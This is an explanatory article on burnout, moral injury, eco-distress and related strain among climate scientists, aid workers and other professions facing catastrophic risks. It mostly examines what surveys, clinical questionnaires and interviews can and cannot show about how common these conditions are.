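# The psychological toll on climate scientists, aid workers, activists, nuclear scientists and public health staff, and its lessons for AI safety

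## The professions compared and the kinds of harm

Psychologists, psychiatrists, sociologists and historians have studied how people are affected by working on catastrophes they cannot be sure of preventing. Five groups recur in this research: climate scientists, humanitarian aid workers, activists, nuclear weapons scientists and arms controllers, and public health staff together with scientists who study pandemics. The harm ranges from ordinary exhaustion to lasting changes in what a person believes about the world. People who work on AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent severe harm from AI systems, report similar strain. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has spoken to therapists who mostly treat people working on threats to humanity's survival.

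Climate scientists study how the Earth's climate is changing and how it may change in future. The catastrophe they study is slow and already under way, with worsening heat, fire, drought and flood. Humanitarian aid workers bring food, water, shelter, health care and protection to people caught in wars and disasters, and usually arrive after the catastrophe has happened. Activists, often unpaid, organise public pressure over dangers such as nuclear war or climate change that they think governments neglect. Nuclear weapons scientists design and maintain warheads, while arms controllers negotiate and verify limits on them. For both groups, the potential catastrophe is nuclear war. Public health staff track outbreaks, run vaccination and testing, and advise the public, while pandemic scientists study the pathogens. They all fear an epidemic that spreads too fast for the response to contain it.

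### Forms of distress

Burnout is the best known of the terms and the most loosely used in everyday speech. Maslach and Leiter (2016), in *Understanding the burnout experience*, define it as a prolonged response to chronic stress on the job, with three dimensions: exhaustion, cynicism or detachment, and a sense of accomplishing little. The standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, scores each dimension separately, and the results can differ widely within one workforce. Jachens, Houdmont and Thomas (2018), in *Effort–reward imbalance and burnout among humanitarian aid workers*, gave it to staff of a large international aid organisation and found 32 per cent at risk on exhaustion, 10 per cent on detachment and 43 per cent on low accomplishment. A single burnout rate for aid workers therefore reflects either one dimension or some combination of them.

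In that survey, Jachens and colleagues also compared the effort staff put in with the respect, promotion prospects and job security they got in return. Staff who gave much and got little had higher odds of severe exhaustion. A finance officer at head office could fit that description without ever meeting a victim of war, and the obvious remedies are a smaller workload and a better contract. The World Health Organization (WHO) likewise ties burnout to work alone, and in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) it lists burnout in its classification of diseases, but not as a medical condition. Some researchers think burnout overlaps so much with depression that the label can keep people from the treatment they need.

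Vicarious trauma is lasting distress, or a lasting change of beliefs, caused by repeated exposure to other people's suffering. *A Scoping Review of Vicarious Trauma Interventions for Service Providers* gives the example of a worker in a domestic violence shelter who regularly helps women abused by their male partners. Over time, what she hears can change her beliefs about herself, other people and the world. The underlying theory is that helpers absorb their clients' experiences into their own system of beliefs. *You're carrying so many people's stories* applies this theory to mental health workers who fly in to serve Inuit communities in Canada. In doctors, according to *Understanding the cost of caring in medicine through personhood*, the change concerns beliefs about safety, trust and justice. A lighter schedule might give the shelter worker rest without reversing the change in her beliefs.

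A related term, secondary traumatic stress, covers symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness, in someone exposed to trauma only indirectly. *Compassion satisfaction, burnout, and secondary traumatic stress in UK therapists* points out that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, so it helps to check which questionnaire a claim about either is based on.

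Moral distress is the distress of knowing the right action but being prevented from taking it. Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984, writing about nurses constrained by their institutions. In *Moral distress*, Brown and Solbakk (2026) describe a nurse who believes that aggressive treatment is causing a terminally ill patient needless suffering, but who lacks the authority to resist the physician's order to continue. Stress counselling would not change the order, which is why Jameton wanted attention on the institution. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) explains that he avoided the word "dilemma" because he thought it softened criticism of hospitals and co-workers.

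Brown and Solbakk think he defined the term too narrowly. When parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, the duty to save the child conflicts with the parents' right to decide, and no hospital reform would change that. If they are right, some moral distress can't be fixed, and managers who promise to fix it will disappoint their staff.

Moral injury is lasting harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs, or from betrayal by those in authority. Clinicians first described it in war veterans. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers had to choose who would receive a ventilator (Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, 2025). VanderWeele and colleagues call distress over such a choice moral distress if it soon fades and moral injury if it persists. Their definition of moral distress is broader than Jameton's. He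 would have called the ventilator choice a dilemma if no option was clearly right. New rationing rules may prevent moral injury in other doctors, but they come too late for those already living with guilt, shame and a loss of trust.

In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association added "moral problem" to its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR. The Human Flourishing Program, which worked for the change, announced it as recognition of moral injury, but the new wording is broader. A moral problem may deserve a clinician's attention but is not classed as a disorder.

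Eco-distress means the painful emotions, including grief, anxiety and anger, that people feel about environmental damage. Camille Parmesan, who studies the effects of climate change on species, had been visiting one ocean reef since 2002 when she said she was unsure about going back. *Climate depression is for real. Just ask a scientist* repeats her reason, which was that she knew she would find more and more of it dead. Her distress came from the damage itself, rather than from an employer's order or a client's story. In *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024), psychologists at the University of Bath argue that eco-distress is not a mental illness, because it rests on an accurate reading of a real threat. This affects treatment, since cognitive therapists often look for beliefs that are worse than the facts, and here the facts may be as bad as the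 belief. But reasonable distress can still ruin someone's sleep, so climate scientists may still need help.

Pre-traumatic stress consists of stress symptoms about a disaster that a person expects. The psychologists Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin identified it in Danish soldiers bound for Afghanistan, some of whom had intrusive images of what might happen to them there. *Pretraumatic Stress Reactions in Soldiers Deployed to Afghanistan* (2015) introduced a checklist for it, modelled on the symptoms of PTSD but covering possible future events. Therapy for PTSD concentrates on memories, and Berntsen argues that therapists should also work on these thoughts about the future. The psychiatrist Lise Van Susteren has used a similar phrase, "pre-traumatic stress disorder", for climate scientists who are intensely preoccupied with thoughts they cannot put out of their minds. Hers is a clinician's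 description, separate from the soldiers' checklist, and the soldiers were leaving for six months, while climate scientists face a threat with no set end.

These conditions are harder to tell apart in a person than on paper. Cox (2011) observes in *How do we keep going?* that burnout, depression and PTSD can all look like low energy and lost motivation in activists. Finding out whether a colleague has grown cynical or keeps reliving an attack means asking about something intimate, which the colleague may not want to disclose.

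### Five sources of strain

The terms above mostly name reactions. The conditions that bring them on cut across the professions, and it helps to separate five.

Exposure to suffering or bad news is the kind of harm outsiders tend to think of, and it takes very different forms. An aid worker may watch people die and be in danger herself, while a climate scientist sees most of the harm from climate change in data and projections, over a whole career.

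Workload and job insecurity attract less sympathy than traumatic events but may do more damage. Jachens and colleagues report that, in studies of the emergency services, staff repeatedly name the organisation of their work as their main source of stress, ahead of traumatic events, and that it is more strongly linked to bad outcomes. Maslach and Leiter list six areas in which a job can fit a person badly: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. Most of these problems could also arise in an ordinary office job. Someone who assumes that relief agency staff suffer because of the disasters may therefore overlook the effects of their work schedules and six-month contracts.

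Climate scientists also face hostility from outside their field. Members of the public disbelieve them, and critics in politics and the media attack them by name. The Bath psychologists found little research on the emotional effects of this, so they cite a study of judicial officers in which more frequent threats were associated with higher PTSD scores. The comparison is plausible, though judges who receive death threats can usually call on court security staff.

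Powerlessness is the strain of giving a warning that nobody acts on. Around 2012 Parmesan became "professionally depressed" and thought of abandoning climate research; she felt that she was finding a huge signal and no one was paying attention. Jeffrey Kiehl, a climate scientist in Colorado, compared it to being a doctor who concludes after detailed observation that a patient needs an operation, only for the patient to reply, "I don't believe you." According to Cox, the stress response prepares a person to fight or flee, and it does harm when neither is possible and the alarm never ends. If so, activism should protect people by giving them something to do about the danger. Peace workers he quotes thought it could, but they also thought that constant awareness of the danger made them more prone to burnout. He found no research that settled whether a feeling of power makes the difference.

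Responsibility for the hazard weighs most obviously on nuclear weapons scientists. Unlike aid workers, who did not start the war they work in, a weapons designer helped to make something that could kill millions, and may sincerely believe that making it keeps the peace. Many questionnaires on moral injury have separate questions about what people did, what they witnessed and who betrayed them, and the designer's case falls under the first. Some pandemic scientists have a similar problem, because they handle pathogens that could start an outbreak if they escaped. Climate scientists may feel guilty about not doing enough, rather than about having created the danger.

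The table sets the five groups against the five sources. Its entries describe what the work tends to involve, not measured levels of distress.

| Group | Suffering or bad news | Workload and insecure jobs | Hostility from outside | Powerlessness | Responsibility for the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | Constant, mostly through data; sometimes at damaged field sites | Dependence on research funding | Attacks by politicians, media and the public | High: governments act slowly or not at all | Low; some guilt about not doing enough |
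| Humanitarian aid workers | Direct, with danger to themselves | High: long hours, hard living conditions, uncertain careers | Armed threats in some postings | High where needs exceed supplies | Low for the crisis; heavier for choices about whom to help |
| Activists | Constant awareness of the danger; sometimes violence | Often unpaid work on top of a job | Confrontation with police and opponents | High: the decision lies with others | Low |
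| Nuclear weapons scientists and arms controllers | Mostly imagined: what the weapons would do | Dependence on state budgets and policy | Protest against designers; suspicion of arms controllers | High for arms controllers when governments abandon treaties | High for designers |
| Public health staff and pandemic scientists | Case and death counts; sometimes patients | Very high during outbreaks | Harassment over public health measures | High when officials overrule advice | Low for most; real for some laboratory scientists |

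The choice of remedy depends on the columns as much as on the form of distress. Police protection helps with threats but not with a budget cut. One person can also have several of these troubles at once. An aid worker with nightmares and an expiring contract, for example, may need both a therapist and a new contract.

### What each kind of study can establish

A survey can show how common something is, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Jachens and colleagues invited all 9,062 employees of their organisation and got 1,980 usable replies, or 22 per cent. The respondents broadly matched the workforce in demographics and job profile, though women were slightly overrepresented. This is somewhat reassuring, but we can't tell from it whether the most exhausted staff were less or more likely to reply. The risk of bias is greater with a convenience sample, in which people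 answer an open invitation and the size of the whole group may be unknown.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the sample. *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 249 climate researchers in Chile. Asked directly how often climate change distressed them, 47 per cent answered "frequently" or "every day". On a questionnaire about specific difficulties, only 2 per cent of the same group said that thinking about climate change almost always or always made it hard to sleep. These answers can both be true, but reporting only one would mislead readers.

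Clinical questionnaires have a screening cut-off, the score above which a person counts as a probable case of a disorder. Burnout researchers use similar thresholds for risk. On the Maslach inventory's exhaustion scale, which runs from 0 to 54, a score of 27 or more conventionally counts as high risk. These thresholds let researchers compare groups, but people just above and just below a threshold differ little, and a questionnaire cannot replace a clinician's diagnosis.

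A one-time survey cannot show whether harsh managers exhaust their staff or exhausted staff rate their managers more harshly. Maslach and Leiter warn that most burnout research has this weakness, and that poor health and burnout each contribute to the other. A cohort study can show the order of events because it measures the same people several times. Aarhus University's *New methods in the fight against post-traumatic stress disorder* describes one in which Berntsen and Rubin questioned 218 soldiers just before deployment, during it and twice afterwards. Pre-traumatic stress before departure predicted later PTSD symptoms, even after the researchers allowed for the symptoms soldiers already had and the combat they saw. Something unmeasured, such as an anxious temperament, could still have caused both the earlier stress and the later symptoms.

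Departure records count attrition, meaning people who leave a job or a field. Their advantage over surveys is that resigning is a bigger step than ticking a box, but they seldom include the full reason someone resigned.

Interviews, letters, fieldwork, memoirs and archives show how people understand what happened to them and what they say helped. A questionnaire would not have produced Kiehl's comparison with the doctor. These sources cannot show how common an experience is, and people who agree to talk or who write memoirs are rarely typical. Several papers can also draw on the same material, which makes the body of evidence look larger than it is. The Bath psychologists began with 2,676 references on climate scientists' mental health and kept fewer than twenty publications, seven of them with original data. Three drew on the same collection of scientists' letters. The reviewers did not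 grade the studies for quality, which a scoping review does not require, so a paper's inclusion does not show that it is strong.

Researchers need a trial to learn what a remedy causes, ideally one that randomly assigns people to receive it or not. Aid workers' risk of anxiety, depression and PTSD is highest in the three to six months after deployment, so a worker who starts counselling on the day she gets home may feel much better a year later, but she might have felt better anyway. Only a comparison with similar workers who went without counselling can separate its effect from ordinary recovery. Maslach and Leiter found few studies that evaluated any treatment for burnout, let alone by random assignment.

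## Opinion surveys of climate scientists

Newspapers and magazines have run several of the surveys on how climate scientists feel. One often repeated figure comes from the journal *Nature*, which in September 2021 emailed an anonymous questionnaire to 233 people who had written or edited the latest assessment from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the United Nations. Ninety-two replied, and 61 per cent of them reported anxiety, grief or other distress over climate change. According to *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, 21 per cent had these feelings frequently.

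Global warming had also made 41 per cent of respondents reconsider where to live and 17 per cent reconsider whether to have children. Paola Arias, a climate scientist at the University of Antioquia in Colombia, told *Nature* that she had decided against having children because of the climate crisis.

In March 2022 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults some of the same questions. Only 35 per cent reported distress, but 18 per cent had reconsidered having children, about the same as among the scientists. Age may explain part of this similarity, since many senior scientists had probably decided whether to have children years before. The comparison is also rough because the scientists came from many countries, and because YouGov weighted its sample to match the American population, whereas *Nature* relied on whoever replied.

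### The people who did not reply

*Nature* received no reply from 141 of the 233 authors and editors. Of the 92 who replied, 61 per cent, or about 56 people, reported distress. (The count is approximate because some respondents skipped questions.) The true share among all 233 could therefore be anywhere from 24 per cent (56 people), if none of the 141 felt distress, to 85 per cent (197 people), if all of them did.

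Neither extreme is believable, but a moderate assumption also changes the figure considerably. If the authors who did not respond felt distress at the rate YouGov found among Americans, 35 per cent, that would add about 49 people to the 56 and lower the share to 45 per cent. The possible range for frequent distress is just as wide, from 8 to 69 per cent.

The direction of the error is also unclear. Gizmodo's *The Scientists Are Terrified* (2021) raised the possibility that "141 happy-go-lucky scientists" ignored the email because they were so sure the world would deal with climate change. The most exhausted authors may equally have deleted it because they couldn't face another questionnaire.

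A bigger survey doesn't solve this problem unless a larger share of the people asked reply. In 2024 the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, approached 843 senior IPCC authors and editors and got about 380 replies. That was four times as many as *Nature* got, but the response rate was only slightly higher, at 45 per cent compared with 39.

Swissinfo (2025), the international service of Switzerland's public broadcaster, got a much higher response rate from a smaller group. It sent 22 questions to 108 climate scientists at Swiss institutions, and 80 completed them. *Switzerland’s climate researchers reveal the emotional side of science* reports that 72 per cent of the 80, or about 58 people, said that their work or the way the climate is changing affected them emotionally. The share among all 108 must therefore lie between 54 and 80 per cent, a majority however the other 28 would have answered.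 This range does not extend to other climate researchers in Switzerland.

### The wording of the questions

The Swiss figure of 72 per cent is higher than *Nature*'s 61, but Swissinfo asked a broader question. People can be emotionally affected without being distressed, and 41 of the 72 percentage points came from respondents who felt this way only "occasionally". Asked about their outlook, 36 per cent of the Swiss respondents chose "alarmed but determined" and 35 per cent "cautiously optimistic". Another 27 per cent described themselves as deeply pessimistic, or as disengaged or emotionally fatigued. Reto Knutti, a climate physicist at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that, unlike some of his students, he does not feel anxious, but he does feel "fear and sadness" at recent developments.

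In March 2025, the Danish newspaper *Politiken* surveyed 281 researchers who work on climate and the green transition. DK Medier's *Knowledge about the climate has a negative impact on the mood* (2025) summarises the results, which varied widely with the reaction asked about. Eighty-five per cent were often frustrated by how slowly the world is cutting its carbon dioxide emissions, and 42 per cent said that what they know about the climate affects their mood negatively or very negatively. More than a quarter occasionally felt anxious or depressed about it, but few often did. DK Medier does not say how many people *Politiken* invited, so it is impossible to calculate how much non-response could have affected these figures.

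*Politiken* also asked about private life, which most of these surveys did not cover. Almost a third of the researchers had been in conflicts, mostly minor, after sharing what they knew about climate change, and 28 per cent sometimes kept quiet in private to avoid an argument.

Damian Carrington, the reporter on the *Guardian* survey, wrote afterwards that the level of "personal anguish" had astonished him, and that many scientists used words like hopeless, broken, infuriated, scared and overwhelmed. Gretta Pecl of the University of Tasmania told him, "I could not feel greater despair over the future." Most respondents felt distress and frustration at how the world is handling the climate crisis, according to an article republished by Oxford University's Environmental Change Institute.

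The exact percentages that Common Dreams (2024), a news site, reported from the survey describe respondents' forecasts of warming. Seventy-seven per cent expected at least 2.5°C by 2100, and only 6 per cent thought the world would keep to 1.5°C. These forecasts shouldn't be read as a measure of despair, because a scientist can expect 3°C of warming without feeling hopeless.

### Anger, guilt and fear

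"Distress" also covers very different feelings. Jovarauskaite and Böhm (2021), in *The emotional engagement of climate experts*, distinguished them in a survey of 215 Lithuanian climate experts, who rated a list of emotions on numbered scales. Some of the emotions rest on a moral judgement, either of other people (contempt and indignation) or of oneself (guilt and shame). Others concern consequences, either those that have already happened (regret and sympathy) or those still to come (worry and fear).

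This distinction affects what might help. An expert who fears floods might feel better if the government built defences, but they would do little for one who despises the government for ignoring the warnings. Contempt and shame are also closer to moral distress and moral injury than to anxiety, so a questionnaire that covers only worry will miss them.

The experts varied widely, and Jovarauskaite and Böhm sorted them into an emotionally engaged group and a disengaged one. Engaged experts were more likely to see the consequences of climate change as uncontrollable, dreadful and morally unacceptable. Government experts were more engaged than academics, which is a little surprising if powerlessness is the main cause of distress, because government experts are closer to the decisions. They may also see more of the decisions that go wrong, but a one-time survey can't show whether that explains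 the difference.

### Online abuse

Questions about climate change do not capture distress caused by other people's hostility. In *Global Hating* (2023), Global Witness, which campaigns for social media companies to do more against abuse, reported on a survey of 468 climate scientists around the world. Thirty-nine per cent (183) had experienced online harassment or abuse related to their work. The scientists who do most to inform the public seem to be the most affected. According to The Story Exchange, 73 per cent of those who appeared in the media at least once a month had experienced such harassment or abuse.

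Abusers mostly attacked the scientists' work or their credibility. But 34 per cent of the women who had received abuse said it targeted their sex or gender a fair amount or a great deal, compared with 3 per cent of the men. Among these scientists, 19 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men had received threats of physical violence. After the abuse, 41 per cent of the scientists were less likely to post about climate change on social media, though 23 per cent were more likely to.

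According to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023), 51 per cent of the scientists who had experienced abuse reported anxiety, 48 per cent a loss of productivity and 21 per cent depression. These 183 scientists were only part of the sample. Among all respondents, the shares were about 20 per cent for anxiety, 19 per cent for lost productivity and 8 per cent, or about 38 people, for depression. The depression was self-reported, not diagnosed. If the invitation mentioned abuse, scientists who had experienced it may have been more willing to take part.

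### Distress and impairment

Feeling bad about climate change is different from being unable to function because of it. König, Breves and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change distress and impairment in Germany*, explain that the difference matters because painful feelings are not always pathological and may even move people to act, while someone who can no longer work or keep up relationships may need treatment immediately. Hepp, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction and behavioral validation of the climate change distress and impairment scale*, built a questionnaire that scores distress and impairment separately.

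Of the surveys of climate scientists, the Chilean one by Sapiains and colleagues makes the comparison most directly. They emailed invitations to research centres, universities and public and private institutions. Of the 382 people who began the questionnaire, 319 answered the questions on climate anxiety, and Sapiains and colleagues excluded 70 of these because they did not do climate research. The remaining 249 were a convenience sample. They were fairly young, with 45 per cent aged 35 or under, and 62 per cent had no children.

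Participants read a definition of climate change anxiety as emotional distress over the expected effects of climate change. They then rated how often they felt it, from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). The average rating was 3.36, and only 5 per cent answered "never".

The researchers then completed a validated climate anxiety scale that the psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia developed and Sapiains and colleagues translated and shortened. It asks how often worry about climate change causes particular difficulties, such as trouble concentrating or enjoying time with friends. This scale also runs from 1 to 5, but the average was 1.94, just under "almost never". Only 3.6 per cent of the researchers, or nine people, said that their concerns almost always or always interfered with getting work done, though a further 27 per cent said "sometimes". Eleven per cent said that thoughts of climate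 change almost always or always made them want to cry.

Researchers who felt more distress also reported more difficulties, though from a low starting point. The correlation was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The midpoint of 3 is the middle of the answer options, not a threshold for illness.

Scores on the climate anxiety scale differed between groups:

| Characteristic | Higher average | Lower average |
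|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 2.05 | Men, 1.77 |
| Children | None, 2.08 | One or more, 1.72 |
| Discipline | Social sciences, 2.07 | Natural sciences, 1.85 |
| Time in climate research | Under 2 years, 1.98 | Over 10 years, 1.70 |

Older researchers also scored lower, with a correlation of −0.36 between age and climate anxiety. Every group average was well below the midpoint, and the differences between groups are modest. Sapiains and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, but older researchers are more likely to have both children and long careers, so age alone might explain much of the difference between the groups in the table.

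The survey team had expected parents to be more anxious and found the reverse. Perhaps fear for the climate put some researchers off having children, or perhaps parents work harder at staying hopeful. Experienced researchers may have scored lower because people learn to cope, a subject that letters and interviews cover better. But generations may also differ, or the most anxious researchers may have left early. Natural scientists may have scored lower than those in other disciplines because they learn in their training about huge changes in the Earth's past, which may make the present ones less of a shock. They may also be less willing to admit to feelings.

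Sapiains and colleagues also gave the same people a standard seven-question screen for general anxiety, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.47 with scores on the climate anxiety scale. Some of the climate anxiety may therefore come from people who worry about many things and would have worried in another job. It is just as possible that fear for the climate makes people more anxious in general.

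The study's main limitation is that it had no comparison group, such as scientists in other fields or Chileans outside science. The whole country has lived through drought, fires and floods, so the results can't show that studying climate change makes people more anxious than they would otherwise be. Sapiains and colleagues suggest comparing researchers with other staff at the same research centres, which would be an inexpensive way to test this.

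Impairment may be more common than the Chilean figures suggest. Steentjes and Roberts (2024), in *Raising alarm bells for a struggling sector*, cite an American report of very high burnout among people who work on climate change and the environment, a group that extends well beyond scientists. The climate anxiety scale would miss much of this, because it counts only difficulties that people attribute to climate change, so a researcher exhausted by grant applications could score 1 on every question. Global Witness's figure of 19 per cent for lost productivity is also well above the Chilean 3.6 per cent, but it could include people who lost a single afternoon, whereas the Chilean figure counts only those with constant or near-constant difficulties.

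People may also not notice that they are impaired. *Climate change anxiety*, a 2026 editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes one in which people with higher climate anxiety did worse on a test of sustained attention, even after the researchers allowed for general anxiety and depression. If the same is true of climate scientists, their own reports understate the harm.

Even so, these surveys indicate fairly clearly that distress is common among the climate scientists who answer them, but that it seriously impairs far fewer. In the Chilean sample, 47 per cent felt distress frequently or every day, about thirteen times the share whose concerns regularly got in the way of work. An institute would be wrong to treat all its climate scientists as patients or to assume that they are all coping.

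Erika Berenguer, who studies the effects of fire on trees in the Amazon, was among those severely affected. After a field season in November 2023 that followed record fires, she developed blisters on her feet and then a stomach disorder that causes nausea and vomiting. The article republished by the Environmental Change Institute attributes the disorder to stress. Berenguer points out that the risk-assessment forms researchers fill in before such trips cover only physical hazards, and that fieldwork insurance does not pay for psychotherapy.

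## Clinical questionnaires given to aid workers

Researchers who study aid workers have more often used questionnaires that psychologists designed to pick out people who may need treatment, whereas most surveys of climate scientists asked them directly how they felt. A typical questionnaire, the Hopkins Symptom Checklist, has ten questions about anxiety and 15 about depression. People rate each symptom over the past week from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("often"). Researchers average the answers for each condition and count anyone who scores at least 1.75 as a probable case. If 30 out of 100 aid workers reach that score on the depression questions, people tend to report the result as "30 per cent have depression".

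That threshold is fairly low. Someone who gives the second-lowest answer to 12 of the 15 depression questions, and "not at all" to the other three, averages 1.8 and counts as a case.

The choice of cut-off can greatly change the share of people who screen positive. In *Assessing the psychological wellbeing and resilience of frontline health workers in Uganda*, 1,800 health workers answered the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression screen scored from 0 to 27. The researchers used a cut-off of 10, which 17.5 per cent reached. A cut-off of 5 would have given 49 per cent, and a cut-off of 15 just under 4 per cent.

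### A review of nine studies

*The occurrence of and factors associated with mental ill-health* (Cameron, McCauley and colleagues, *PLOS ONE*, 2024) reviewed research on aid workers published between 2005 and 2020. Only nine studies, with 3,619 participants in total, met its criteria.

| Condition | Range across studies | Pooled share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 6.5–52.8% | 31% | 11–62% |
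| Burnout | 8.5–32% | 26% | 21–31% |
| Anxiety | 3.8–38.5% | 18% | 9–34% |
| Depression | 10.4–39.0% | 24% | 15–36% |
| PTSD | 0–25% | 10% | 3–28% |

Rates of anxiety and depression were lowest among aid workers who had not yet left on their assignments. Among those already in the field or back from it, anxiety ranged from 7.8 to 38.5 per cent and depression from 17.1 to 39 per cent. Both were highest among 277 workers in South Sudan during a civil war. Cameron and colleagues warn that the studies used different questionnaires, but all three studies of depression used the Hopkins checklist, so place and timing probably explain more of the range in depression rates than the choice of questionnaire does.

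The range for PTSD has a different problem, because its upper end comes from a questionnaire with no scale for PTSD. That figure is from 53 aid workers in Darfur who completed the Professional Quality of Life scale, which measures burnout, secondary traumatic stress and satisfaction from helping others. The lower end comes from 66 people who worked in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake.

The review's abstract presents its pooled results as "odds ratios", such as 0.32 for depression, but they are plain odds, as one of the paper's own tables labels them. Plain odds are the number of people above the cut-off divided by the number below it, so 0.32 means about 24 probable cases for every 76 other workers. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and this analysis had no second group. The figure therefore doesn't mean that aid workers are a third as likely as other people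 to be depressed, and the results can't be used to tell whether aid workers are worse off than anyone else.

The pooled figures are not very reliable, even as simple percentages. Burnout has the narrowest interval, but 1,980 of the 2,537 people in that estimate worked for the single agency that Jachens and colleagues surveyed, and that agency's 32 per cent counts only high exhaustion. For depression, it seems safe to say that between one in seven and one in three of the workers studied scored above the cut-off.

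### Burnout at Kakuma and in a large agency

*Mental health and burnout among humanitarian aid workers at Kakuma refugee camp* (Ahmed, Ko and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher burnout rate. The camp, in north-western Kenya, houses about 288,000 refugees, and temperatures there pass 40°C. Of the 129 aid workers who were given questionnaires, 65.1 per cent were reported to have burnout, 64.2 per cent anxiety and 56 per cent depression.

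These percentages describe the 109 people left after the researchers excluded questionnaires with duplicate or missing entries. (They say they excluded 29, which doesn't fit their other figures.) Of these, 71 people, or 65 per cent, had burnout, but in a sample this small that percentage could be off by about nine points either way by chance. The larger uncertainty is what "burnout" means here, because Ahmed and colleagues report only a yes or no and do not explain how they combined the Maslach inventory's three scales. When asked about stressors, only 54 per cent said they were emotionally exhausted, which is odd if 65 per cent were burned out. The anxiety figure is even less reliable because it comes from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

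The links with working conditions are more believable. Staff who worked long hours had about three times the odds of burnout, and those who felt fairly paid had half the odds of depression. One camp psychologist described being understaffed and close to tears over needs they could not meet, which sounds more like moral distress than tiredness.

Earlier surveys collected by Jachens and colleagues found high exhaustion in 21 to 45 per cent of aid workers, detachment in 10 to 24 per cent and low accomplishment in 23 to 49 per cent. Rates at the agency they studied fell within or at the edge of each range. Exhaustion there was less common in places the agency rated as high hardship (26 per cent) than in low-hardship ones (35 per cent), and most common in Switzerland (45 per cent). This fits the idea that the organisation of the work matters more than the danger, although agencies may also send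 their most resilient staff to the hardest places.

### Questionnaires checked against interviews

In *From Stress to Strength*, Martinmäki (2024) tested whether people who score above the cut-offs are actually ill. For her doctorate at Utrecht University, she followed international staff of the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), most of them on assignments of less than a year. When they came back, they filled in the usual questionnaires, and 320 of them also had a structured clinical interview with one of two psychologists from outside MSF. The psychologists worked through the diagnostic criteria for each disorder, and their ratings agreed almost perfectly.

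| Condition | Above the questionnaire cut-off | Diagnosed at interview | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any anxiety disorder | 20% | 6.6% | 3 times |
| PTSD | 2.4% | 0.3% | 8 times |
| Major depression | 32% | 1.3% | 25 times |

The interviews found four people with major depression and one with PTSD. Someone just back from a field hospital may sleep badly and have little energy. Both count towards a depression score, but a clinician can ask whether they are signs of depression or only the effects of a hard few months.

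The exact multiples are uncertain. Nearly 490 people completed the questionnaires, so the two columns describe slightly different groups. There were also only four cases of depression, and two more would have cut the factor of 25 to about 17. Some staff may have held back because the interviews were part of their return to the office and they may have wanted another assignment. But concealment would have to be very common to explain the whole gap between 32 per cent and 1.3 per cent.

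A reasonably good test can produce this kind of gap when few people are ill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency screens 2,000 workers and 100 of them (5 per cent) are ill. The test correctly flags 80 per cent of the ill workers, which is 80 people, and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the 1,900 healthy workers, which is 285. It therefore flags 365 people, or 18 per cent of the staff, but only 80 of them, about one in five, are ill.

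The size of the error depends on how common the illness is. If 40 per cent of the workers were ill, the same test would flag 41 per cent, and most of those people would be ill. Dividing the Kakuma or South Sudan figures by 25 would therefore be a mistake. They are probably too high, but nobody can say by how much without interviewing people there.

The questionnaires are still useful for picking out people for a second look. Wrongly flagging a healthy worker leads only to an unneeded conversation, while missing a sick one may do far more harm. Martinmäki recommends cut-offs set specifically for aid workers, with an interview for anyone who scores above them. She also stresses that people who score high without having a disorder may still be suffering and need support.

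The interviews also showed that 12 per cent of the MSF staff had an alcohol use disorder, mostly mild, which questions about mood would miss. The worldwide rate is about 4 per cent for alcohol and other drug use disorders combined. The staff's rate of depression, however, was below the 5.4 per cent that Martinmäki cites for the general population. This does not show that aid work protects anyone, because MSF selects its staff and people who are unwell may not apply. Comparisons with the general population also need caution because diagnostic methods differ, as *Workforce mental health as health security infrastructure* points out for emergency workers.

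### National and international staff

Martinmäki's sample left out national staff, who work in their own countries and make up about 90 per cent of aid workers. International staff were also overrepresented in Cameron and colleagues' review. They made up nearly half of the people in it, and five of the nine studies covered only them.

Expatriate and local staff seem to have different troubles. In the agency that Jachens and colleagues surveyed, 34 per cent of expatriates scored as high risk for exhaustion, compared with 29 per cent of local staff, and expatriates were also more likely to feel that they accomplished little. They are far from family and friends and may arrive with unrealistic hopes of what they can achieve. But an earlier study in Kosovo, which Martinmäki cites, found more psychological distress among national staff. There is a slight sign of the same pattern in her own data,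 where international workers who had once been national staff in their home countries reported more PTSD symptoms and less exhaustion than their colleagues.

National staff may have lived through the disaster themselves before working on it. Some face threats for working with a foreign organisation, particularly on subjects such as women's rights, and they do not leave after six months. It is fairest to compare them with their neighbours. According to the research Martinmäki reviews, national staff have rates of PTSD, depression and anxiety that are similar to or higher than those of people in comparable places. Where the rates are similar, the war may be harming staff more than the job is.

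### Vicarious trauma

Some aid workers spend their days listening to displaced people to work out what they need. *Compassion satisfaction and compassion fatigue in humanitarian aid workers* describes how this involves hearing about torture, kidnapping and the deaths of relatives. Hearing these accounts could plausibly cause lasting harm of its own, but there is little evidence that separates its effects from those of direct danger and ordinary work stress.

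MSF staff witnessed far more potentially traumatic events than they experienced themselves. On a single assignment they personally experienced an average of 0.7 events, such as an assault or a road accident, and the average was about 2.6 when witnessed events were included. Forty-four per cent had seen severe human suffering. With each additional event, the odds of scoring above the cut-off were about 13 per cent higher for anxiety and 10 per cent higher for depression. But this analysis combined experienced and witnessed events, so it cannot show the effect of witnessing alone.

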